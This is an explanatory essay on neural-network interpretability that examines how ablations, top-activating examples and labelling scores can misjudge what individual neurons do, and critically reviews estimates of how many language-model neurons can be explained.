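None of this contradicts the finding about beds. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn to classify images well with neurons that are much less selective, but a network that has already learned to recognize bedrooms with the help of a bed neuron can still depend on it. And because they penalized selectivity for classes, their experiment doesn't show whether networks could do without neurons for snow or beds.

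### When ablation understates a neuron's importance

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the activation. Zero seems a natural choice for a ReLU neuron that usually outputs zero. If such a neuron has an activation of 10 on 5% of inputs and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.5, so replacing its activation with the mean gives it a small activation on the 95% of inputs where it should have none. For the always-on neuron from the ranking example, zero is the more disruptive choice. Its activation is 8 on every picture, so replacing it with the mean changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes a constant that later layers may depend on.

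Morcos and colleagues found that setting the activations of increasingly large groups of neurons to their means did more damage to CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout. Both methods are called ablation, so a neuron's measured importance can differ between two studies that ablate it.

Redundancy causes a different error, since deleting neurons one at a time makes those that duplicate each other look unimportant. According to Leavitt and Morcos, this may have affected a 2018 study by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, in which single deletions agreed with the DeepMind results but cumulative deletions suggested that selectivity was useful. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also attributes some of a network's robustness to features that several neurons represent. That study found some neurons that mattered for most classes, some that mattered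 for only a few, and some that didn't matter at all. Without group deletions, however, it's unclear whether the neurons that didn't seem to matter were useless or duplicated.

Later parts of a network can also change what they do in response to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at the logit of the model's preferred answer (the score that the model converts into a probability). They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and compared two quantities:

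- The direct effect is how much the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with every other layer held fixed.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when the later layers are free to respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. But ablating an early or middle attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than usual. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer directly added 10 to the logit of "baseball", ablating it would lower the logit by only about 3.

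The size of this error varies between layers. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be more robust to ablation, in which case ranking components by the damage their removal causes would understate the most important ones most. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, doesn't explain the compensation, because the team's model was trained without it. Their experiments removed whole layers, so they don't show how much a model would compensate for the loss of a single neuron.

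More recent work suggests that such responses are part of normal operation in many language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. They treated what each layer adds to the model's internal state as an arrow and measured the cosine of the angle between successive arrows, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The average was about −0.2, whereas the cosine for two unrelated arrows in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost always be very close to 0.

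The team tested whether the second layer was reacting to the first by changing the size of the first layer's contribution before it reached the second. Doubling it made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the second layer add some of it back, especially early in the model. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such large changes put the model in states it wouldn't normally reach.

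These experiments again concern layers, but they matter for labelling neurons because the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, did most of the cancelling. A neuron may therefore activate strongly and add something to the model's state that the next layer removes, or it may itself remove something an earlier layer added. A list of the neuron's top-activating examples would not reveal either effect.

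### Relearning a deleted concept

Deletion tests measure how a network performs with its current weights. Lo and colleagues tested what happens when training continues after the deletion. They trained three small language models to find names in text, ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, and deleted the top half. They then trained each model again on the same task and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

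| Model and neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | After 2 rounds of retraining | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After half of its neurons were deleted, DistilBERT almost completely lost the ability to find names, but it regained nearly all of it after two passes through the training data. Lo and colleagues take the initial loss as confirmation that they had removed the most important neurons. The DistilGPT2 results don't support that interpretation, since deleting a random half of its neurons did far more damage than deleting the half most associated with place names. Without a similar comparison for DistilBERT, we can't tell whether deleting any half of its neurons would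 have caused the same loss.

The training data included place names with their correct labels, so the models were learning the concept again from examples, which makes the recovery less surprising. The concept's new location is more informative. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most associated with places fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%.

Many of the neurons that took on the concept had already responded to something similar, though only loosely. Before the deletion, the words that most activated one DistilBERT neuron included "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred". "Damascus" joined the list during retraining, and by the end the list included "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". A label written before the deletion would no longer have described that neuron well.

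### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons affect a model's predictions without representing anything in the text. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined entropy neurons, named after the standard measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These neurons are in the last MLP layer and have unusually large outgoing weights, but they hardly favour any token over another.

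They work through the model's final normalization step. Just before the model calculates its logits, it divides its internal state *x* by a measure of that state's size, *σ*(*x*), and multiplies the result by a matrix *W* that has a row for every token. Leaving out some details,

logits = *W* *x* / *σ*(*x*)

An entropy neuron adds a vector *v* for which *W* *v* is almost zero. The numerator of each logit barely changes, but the denominator grows with the size of the state, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. This lowers the model's confidence without changing which token is most likely. Logits of 4, 2 and 0, for example, give three tokens probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%.

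To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced individual neurons' activations with their means, once letting *σ* change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding *σ* fixed did not significantly change the effect of the replacement. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of that effect, sometimes nearly all of it. A researcher who judged importance by a neuron's direct contribution to the logits would have dismissed these neurons. The team found similar neurons in larger models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

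One of the six neurons was especially active when text repeated itself. Language models become very confident in repeated passages because they can copy what came next the first time. The team gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the second copy, kept this neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. In ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse and reduced the penalty for confident mistakes.

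Because the neuron responds to a state of the model, its top-activating passages might share no topic, and a method that looks for one could label the neuron poorly or discard it. The six neurons don't show that such neurons are common, because Stolfo and colleagues also selected them, by searching for large weights with little direct effect.

They also described token-frequency neurons, which move a model's predictions towards or away from how often each token occurs in general. One such neuron in Pythia 410M, a small open model, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Labelling the neuron "promotes rare words" would be accurate, but would leave out that it makes the model less confident.

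## What do a neuron's strongest activations leave out?

After choosing a neuron, a researcher still has to choose which inputs to study it on. Most labelling methods start with the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. A label can fit all of these and still be wrong for most of the inputs on which the neuron fires.

### When every top example fits

Suppose a probe dataset has 100,000 pictures, and 1,000 of them show dogs. A neuron fires (has an activation above zero) on 900 of the dog pictures and on 4,950 of the others. Two fractions describe how well the label "dog" fits:

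recall = dog pictures that activate the neuron / all dog pictures = 900/1,000 = 90%  
precision = dog pictures that activate the neuron / all pictures that activate it = 900/5,850 ≈ 15%

The neuron almost always activates on pictures of dogs, yet about 85% of the pictures that activate it have no dog in them. It activates on only 5% of the pictures without dogs, but there are 99 times as many of those as pictures with dogs.

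The top 20 pictures may still all be dogs. Suppose the neuron's activations on the 900 dogs follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its activations on the 4,950 other pictures follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. The top 20 dogs will have activations of about 3.0 or more, and the chance that at least one of the other pictures reaches 3.0 is well under 1%.

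Over the whole dataset, about 35% of the neuron's total activation comes from pictures without dogs. The dog pictures contribute 900 × 2.0 = 1,800 and the others 4,950 × 0.2 = 990. Defenders of top-activating examples can reply that strong activations matter more, since an activation of 2.0 has ten times the direct effect on the next layer that one of 0.2 has, but the 35% already accounts for this because it weights each picture by its activation.

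How much this matters depends on what the later layers do. If they ignored every activation below 1.0, the remaining activations would identify dogs with 96% precision and 88% recall. But if they add the neuron's output to that of many others, the weak activations also affect the result. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* reports preliminary experiments in which an image network used several ranges of activation, not just the highest, to make its decisions.

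### One neuron, three meanings

A neuron's label can also depend on which dataset the top examples came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final-layer summary of a sentence as a neuron. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked what a particular song meant. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase or a business card from a pocket.

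Neuron 221 was not unusual. The team randomly chose neurons and asked annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random mixtures of neurons, about the same rate as for single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar result in image networks.

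Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Imagine a map on which sentences with similar meanings lie close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The northernmost sentences in the Quora region will probably be neighbours and so share a topic, while those in the Wikipedia region will probably share a different one. The same would happen in any other direction, whether or not the model uses that direction.

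The team also found that annotators differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, but removing those sentences did not remove the illusion.

The results were more encouraging across the whole range of activations. The team divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, it did so for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none. Some neurons therefore do track a property across very different kinds of text, but the top ten sentences from one dataset are a poor way to identify those neurons.

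### Testing a label for both kinds of error

To estimate a label's precision and recall, a researcher must separately collect inputs that fit the label and inputs that activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* for the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels.

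To measure recall, Huang and colleagues had a second language model write sentences containing words that fit the label, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and had the second model judge whether each string fitted the label. Recall was 64% and precision 50%. (They use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire.) For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

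The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as firing. A neuron that responded strongly to its concept and very weakly to many other things would have low precision, even if the weak responses had little effect on later layers.

A label can score well with Bills and colleagues' method but badly on this test because their method used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but not on "2001", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so the label looks right. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages mentions it and reveals the mistake is only about 0.5%.

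The team then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For a neuron labelled "years", they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They swapped activations this way for larger and larger groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept, on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital.

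On most tasks, the groups of neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random groups of the same size. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer on any task tested, so a fair part of the failure may come from analyzing neurons one at a time rather than from GPT-4's wording.

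Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30% of all the labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Anyone testing that label first has to decide whether it includes pasta or cheese.

### How wrong is a "building" neuron?

Users of a labelled network might accept imperfect labels if each came with an error rate. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tried to provide error rates for labels from concept induction. They took 64 neurons near the output of a network that recognises scenes, collected pictures for each label from Google Images, and counted how often each neuron fired on pictures that did and didn't fit its label.

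| Neurons and label | Fire on pictures that fit | Fire on other pictures | Exceed 20% of maximum on other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0, "building" | 89% | 72% | 40% |
| Neuron 22, "skyscraper" | 99% | 55% | 22% |
| Neurons 22, 54 and 63 together, "skyscraper" | 95% | 29% | 3% |

The "building" neuron fires on most pictures, whatever they show. Requiring a stronger activation reduces these errors, and so does requiring several neurons with the same label to fire at once, which suggests that the network spreads information about skyscrapers across a group of neurons. For the stricter cut-offs, though, the published table gives only how often the neurons fire on pictures of other things, so it's unclear how many pictures of buildings and skyscrapers they would miss.

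Dalal and colleagues call the rate at which a neuron fires on pictures without its concept the error margin, and interpret it as the share of detections that are wrong. But that share also depends on how common the concept is. Their "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, so they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. Suppose 100 pictures in 10,000 show a buffet. The neuron fires at all on 84% of buffet pictures, so it can detect at most 84 of them, while 12.4% of the other 9,900 pictures gives about 1,225 false alarms. At least about 94% of its detections would then be wrong.

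False-alarm rates also varied between sets of pictures. On 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, a standard collection of labelled scenes, many neurons had fewer false alarms than on Google's pictures, but the buffet neuron's false-alarm rate doubled to 26%.

### Labels for ranges of activation

If weaker activations have causes of their own, one remedy is to label them separately. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* gives each band of activations its own logical formula. Its main findings are that some bands, typically the weakest, are "unspecialized", meaning they don't really match any concept, and that labels tend to become more specific as activations rise.

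*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives average scores for this method on the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 that recognises places. Formulas could contain up to three concepts. In the table below, precision is the share of a band's active area that carries the label, and recall is the share of the label's area that the band covers.

| Band | IoU | Precision | Recall |
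|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest activations) | 0.22 | 35% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 32% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 23% | 14% |
| 5 (strongest activations) | 0.07 | 18% | 14% |

Chance overlap makes the weakest band appear to have the best labels. Weak activations cover a large part of most pictures, and when no concept fits them, the search falls back on a common one such as "building". The figures for the strongest band are more informative. On average, even the best available formula covered less than a fifth of the area where the neuron was most active.

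One reason may be that the list of concepts is too short. La Rosa and Gilpin's newer method replaces outlines drawn by people with outlines from a segmentation model, which can mark any object or property that the user names. For the place-recognition network, this made the labels slightly better in the strongest band (an IoU of 0.08) and slightly worse in the weakest.

The new method helped more with a network that identifies bird species, for which no suitable outlines existed. The older method, using outlines from ordinary scenes, produced labels such as "pool table". A hundred people rated from 1 to 5 how many of the concepts in a label were relevant to the task. The older method averaged 1.5 and the new one 4.3. Some of that improvement came from the researchers refining the list of bird concepts by hand.

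The two methods also disagreed most about the strongest activations, which are the ones researchers usually study. On the place-recognition network, their labels shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest band but only 56% in the strongest. Some of the disagreement is trivial, as when one label mentions a CD player and the other a video player for what is probably the same object. Still, a label for a neuron's strongest activations depends considerably on who or what outlined the pictures.

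Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, start from concepts instead of bands. They record a neuron's activations on all the texts about one topic, such as sport, and find that the values roughly follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. They then assign the topic the range

*μ* − 2.5*σ* to *μ* + 2.5*σ*

which contains about 99% of its activations. Their "neurons" are elements of the state that a language model passes from layer to layer, not MLP neurons.

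To test the ranges, the team tried to make models forget one topic using two methods. The first set the chosen neurons to zero on every input, and the second did so only when their activations fell inside the topic's range. In GPT-2, which sorted news articles into four topics, both methods lowered accuracy on the target topic by 85–87 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by about 16 points with the first method and 6 with the second. In Llama-3.2-3B, the second method also did much less harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

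However, the separation between topics is far from clean. When Llama-3.2-3B sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, erasing one category by its ranges still lowered scores on the others by 66 points, compared with 91 for full deletion. This is partly because the ranges are wide. If two topics have equally wide bell curves with means one standard deviation apart, the range for one contains 93% of the other's activations. At three standard deviations apart, it still contains 31%.

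Haider and colleagues emphasise how little the curves overlap, but the overlap was smallest in the neurons that ranked highest for a topic. It was larger in middle-ranked neurons and largest in the lowest-ranked ones. A method designed to correct for one kind of selection can therefore look better than it is if it is judged mainly on top-ranked neurons, which is another kind of selection.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

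Other methods still use a neuron's strongest activations but allow several descriptions per neuron. According to Haider and colleagues, PRISM (Kopf and colleagues, 2025) gathers the inputs that activate a neuron most, groups similar ones, and has a language model summarize each group.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has one language model list every pattern it finds in a neuron's top passages. A second model breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering step merges those that mean the same thing. The method then repeatedly rewrites each description, tracking how well each version predicts the neuron's activations on new text. This rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05–0.10 in all three models tested. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

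Liu and colleagues found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. I wouldn't take these numbers as a count of what the neurons represent, which researchers disagree about. The first step deliberately keeps every plausible pattern, and the clustering settings affect how many remain. Since all the passages come from the top of the activation range, the method can also miss whatever causes moderate activations.

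Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample the whole range of activations, but they study the features of a transcoder rather than neurons. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates an MLP layer using sparse features. They divide a feature's activations into 20 bands and draw 100 examples, favouring the bands with few members so that the sample includes the rare strong activations as well as the many weak ones. They then group the examples by which earlier parts of the model caused the feature to activate, so two passages on different topics can share a group if the same parts caused the activation.

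Another way to avoid depending on top examples is to examine a neuron's weights, which requires no examples. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method for splitting a neuron's weights into parts. The weights that determine when a neuron fires form a list of numbers, *w*. Multiplying *w* by the matrix that the model uses to turn its internal state into token scores gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few related tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero, the neuron probably responds to one concept. If no tokens stand out, it may respond to several.

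ROTATE searches for a list *v* that is close to *w* but whose token scores are more concentrated. It does so by minimizing

−*λ* log(1 + kurtosis of *v*'s token scores) + 1 − cos(*w*, *v*)

Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme. The cosine term keeps *v* close to the original weights, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The result is one "channel". The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times. A language model describes each channel.

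To check that the channels affect when a neuron fires, the team removed one channel at a time from the weights. The neuron's activation fell close to zero on inputs that matched the removed channel and barely changed on others. In another test, a language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel description from five candidates. It was right 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 36–49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders.

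The team then combined the channel descriptions into full neuron descriptions and compared them with Transluce's, which come mainly from top-activating text. A language model judged the descriptions for 150 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B. ROTATE's advantage was greatest on inputs ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, where its descriptions won 63–69% of the comparisons. A simpler method that combined top examples with the tokens suggested by the weights roughly tied with ROTATE on the top 100 inputs but did worse on lower-ranked ones. This is direct evidence that descriptions based on the strongest activations fit less well when activations are weaker.

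However, ranks 100 to 500 are still near the top of a large collection, and none of these comparisons covers a typical weak activation. Avrahamy and colleagues also concentrated on layers where token scores are a good guide to the weights, so the method may work less well in other layers.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

Some causes of a neuron's behaviour can never appear in its top-activating examples, because the neuron is most active when they are absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can implement this with a positive weight on one feature and a negative weight on another. For instance, a neuron that helps to recognise Irish setters might be activated by a setter's snout and suppressed by the snouts of other breeds.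 Its top images would show setters but not the breeds that suppress it.

To find the concepts that suppress a neuron, the team looked for the image patches that lower its activation most, measured before the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero. For each neuron in a late layer, they then took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each.

| Patch added to the top 100 images | Mean activation, VGG-19 | Mean activation, ResNet-50 |
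|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patch removed about two-thirds of the activation in VGG-19 and more than 80% in ResNet-50, even though everything that normally excited the neuron was still in the picture. The random patches rule out the possibility that any pasted square would do this. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer. The experiment used the most suppressive patch found for each neuron, so it shows how strong suppression can be, not how much of it occurs in ordinary pictures.

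Labels containing NOT don't capture this effect. Mu and Andreas's formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" means that the neuron's strongest activations fall outside blue areas, which could be true even if blue had no influence on the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the concepts that such formulas exclude, the mean activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for the same neurons when the patches were random.

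Overlooking a concept that suppresses a neuron can leave a network's bias partly uncorrected. The team trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions after adding a colourful patch to every benign example, so that it could learn to look for the patch instead of the lesion. A standard correction trained it not to use the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. But the network still used the absence of a patch as evidence of a malignant one, and when the team put patches on the malignant examples instead, it recognised only 17% of them as malignant. Correcting for absence as well raised this to 43%. It also brought average accuracy on photographs without patches to 81%, matching a network trained without the bias.

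### Which scores notice a bad label?

All these comparisons rely on a score for how well a label fits, and many such scores fail to penalize obvious mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The table uses precision and recall as defined above, so the two terms are again swapped relative to the paper.

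| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, precision alone doesn't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and recall alone doesn't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Probably the most common test is to ask people whether a label fits a neuron's top examples. This measures only precision, and only for the strongest activations, so it favours overly broad labels.

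Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for any score. In the missing labels test, they start from a correct set of labels, such as a mark on every picture that shows a dog, and randomly erase half of the marks. In the extra labels test, they add marks to inputs that don't show the concept. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

In the example with 1,000 dogs among 100,000 pictures, some scores fail because they barely change when half the dogs lose their marks. The neuron's mean activation is initially 1.80 on dog pictures and 0.01 on the rest, a difference of 1.79. After half the marks are removed, the difference is 1.78, because the 500 dogs still marked are as typical as before and the 500 unmarked ones are too few to change the mean of the other 99,000 pictures much. The probability that a marked picture activates the neuron more than an unmarked one also barely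 changes, from 0.948 to 0.945. IoU falls by about half, from 0.15 to 0.08. Precision passes this test but fails the other, because marking 1,000 random pictures as dogs would raise it slightly, from 15% to 16%.

Only five of the 18 scores the team examined passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over every possible cut-off. The difference of means failed, as did AUC, which measures how reliably one group of inputs ranks above another. The main score of the *CoSy* benchmark, on which LINE averaged 0.95, is a form of AUC and is not among the five.

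Correlation passed the checks only when the team calculated it on a fair sample. It failed on the mixture of top and random passages that Bills and colleagues used, which is consistent with the example of the years 2000 and 2001. The team also points out that passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. IoU passed, but Network Dissection applies it only to the top 0.5% of activations.

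## How many neurons can be explained when they are not hand-picked?

Estimates of the share of a language model's neurons that people can explain range from under 2% to about 90%. The estimates come from different models and use different definitions of "explained", and some aren't counts of neurons.

### Early counts

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), a nonlinearity designed to make neurons easier to understand. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of MLP neurons in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models, which performed equally well. But SoLU may have made some of the remaining features harder to find, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't necessarily mean the network as a whole is easier to read.

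The 2023 test by Bills and colleagues was stricter because an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations. Predicted and actual activations reached a correlation of 0.8 for fewer than 1% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Nick Cammarata started that project at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

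Anthropic's researchers also found single neurons hard to interpret that year. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), they trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and also rated the model's own neurons for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which, Cammarata explains, meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

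A program can count the neurons that have certain simple properties. In 2023 Elena Voita and colleagues counted neurons that never fire, detect particular tokens, or track a token's position in the text. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur when the same kind of model is retrained from a different random start. Identifying these properties does not explain a neuron, since a neuron can recur in every training run without anyone knowing what it does.

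Dead neurons, which never fire, also complicate estimates of coverage. Suppose 20% of a network's neurons are dead and a researcher can explain 40% of the others. The researcher has explained 32% of all neurons, 40% of the live ones, or 52% of all neurons if "never fires" counts as an explanation.

### From 1.7% to 70%

Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. He drew 500 of its neurons at random and judged that about 70% had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The standard error for a random sample of this size is

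√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.02

so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. If Cammarata had judged every neuron by the same standard, the share would probably have been between 66% and 74%. The size of the network hardly affects this margin, so 500 neurons can represent 307,200 about as well as they could represent 30,000.

The margin covers only the luck of the draw, however, and not mistakes by the judge. Suppose a share *p* of neurons really have one main meaning, the judge recognizes all of them, and the judge also sees a main meaning in a fraction *f* of the rest. The measured share is then

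*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in 14% of random sets of sentences. If *f* were also 14%, a measured 70% would correspond to a true share of 65%. If *f* were 40%, the true share would be only 50%. Showing that neurons are special would also require the 70% to be clearly higher than the result for random mixtures of neurons judged in the same way.

For a modern language model, Cammarata's estimate is higher still. In "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The three headline figures differ in what they count and how:

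| Figure | Model | What is counted | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | An explanation predicts the activations well |
| 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | A judge finds one main meaning |
| 90% | Qwen3-32B | Poles | A judge finds one main job |

In *I Can See Everything* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Even the first two figures, which describe the same network, can't be compared directly, because a neuron can pass either test and fail the other.

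A hypothetical neuron might fire only in passages about ships, on one word in ten, and always with the same strength. A judge would probably say that it has one main meaning. Suppose the explanation "ships" is then scored on ten passages of 100 words, five of them about ships. A model given only the explanation predicts the same activation for all 500 words in the ship passages and zero elsewhere. Its predictions have a correlation of only 0.23 with the real activations, because the explanation identifies the topic but not which words the neuron fires on.

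A neuron with two unrelated meanings could also have an explanation that predicts its activations perfectly. For example, if a neuron fires on every mention of pizza and every mention of the Roman Empire, that explanation could be "pizza or the Roman Empire".

Some of the increase from 1.7% to 70% probably reflects real progress, since the AI tools that help write and check explanations are much better than in 2023. Finding out how much would require applying both tests to the same neurons with the same tools.

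### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's case also rests on a new reading of InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, number 4e:55, which he helped to make famous in a 2020 paper.

When Cammarata looked at the neuron's images again, he asked what single thing they might have in common, and saw that the neuron detects a V shape. Cat faces taper towards the chin, and a car seen from an angle comes to a point at the front. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata told MIT Technology Review he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

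An imaginative observer can find something in common between almost any two sets of pictures, so the V-shape label needs a test on images that the old label, cats and cars, didn't cover. A neuron that detected only cats and cars should not respond to flames or pool tables. This neuron responds to both, which supports the V shape, though the evidence would be more convincing if someone had predicted those responses before seeing them.

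The new label may also be too broad. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This revision affects how well the label fits, though Head Topics describes it as a clarification. If the neuron responds about equally to every V shape, then "V shape" is the right label and the neuron has one meaning. If it responds much more to cats and cars than to a plain letter V, the label would predict many activations that don't occur. A researcher could settle this by measuring the neuron's responses to many V shapes, and to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V.

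Cammarata found other neurons of this kind in InceptionV1. More than a hundred respond to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share, and he believes nobody had noticed them before. He advises researchers puzzled by a neuron to try describing it without groups of nouns, because a list such as "cats, cars and foxes" can hide a shape or direction they all share.

### Offshoots

Many neurons respond to things with no common property. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and can then start responding to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

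Superposition would also produce neurons with several meanings, but those meanings need not be related. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should resemble an earlier one, and the intermediate steps should appear in the right order during training.

To look for those steps, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they were expanding into reasonable, neighbouring concepts. This is a good stress test, since choosing the least legible neurons works against his hypothesis. But "reasonable" is again a judgement, and it's easy to see a connection between two concepts once we know that the same neuron responds to both. A firmer test would have people rate how closely concepts are related without knowing which ones came from the same neuron.

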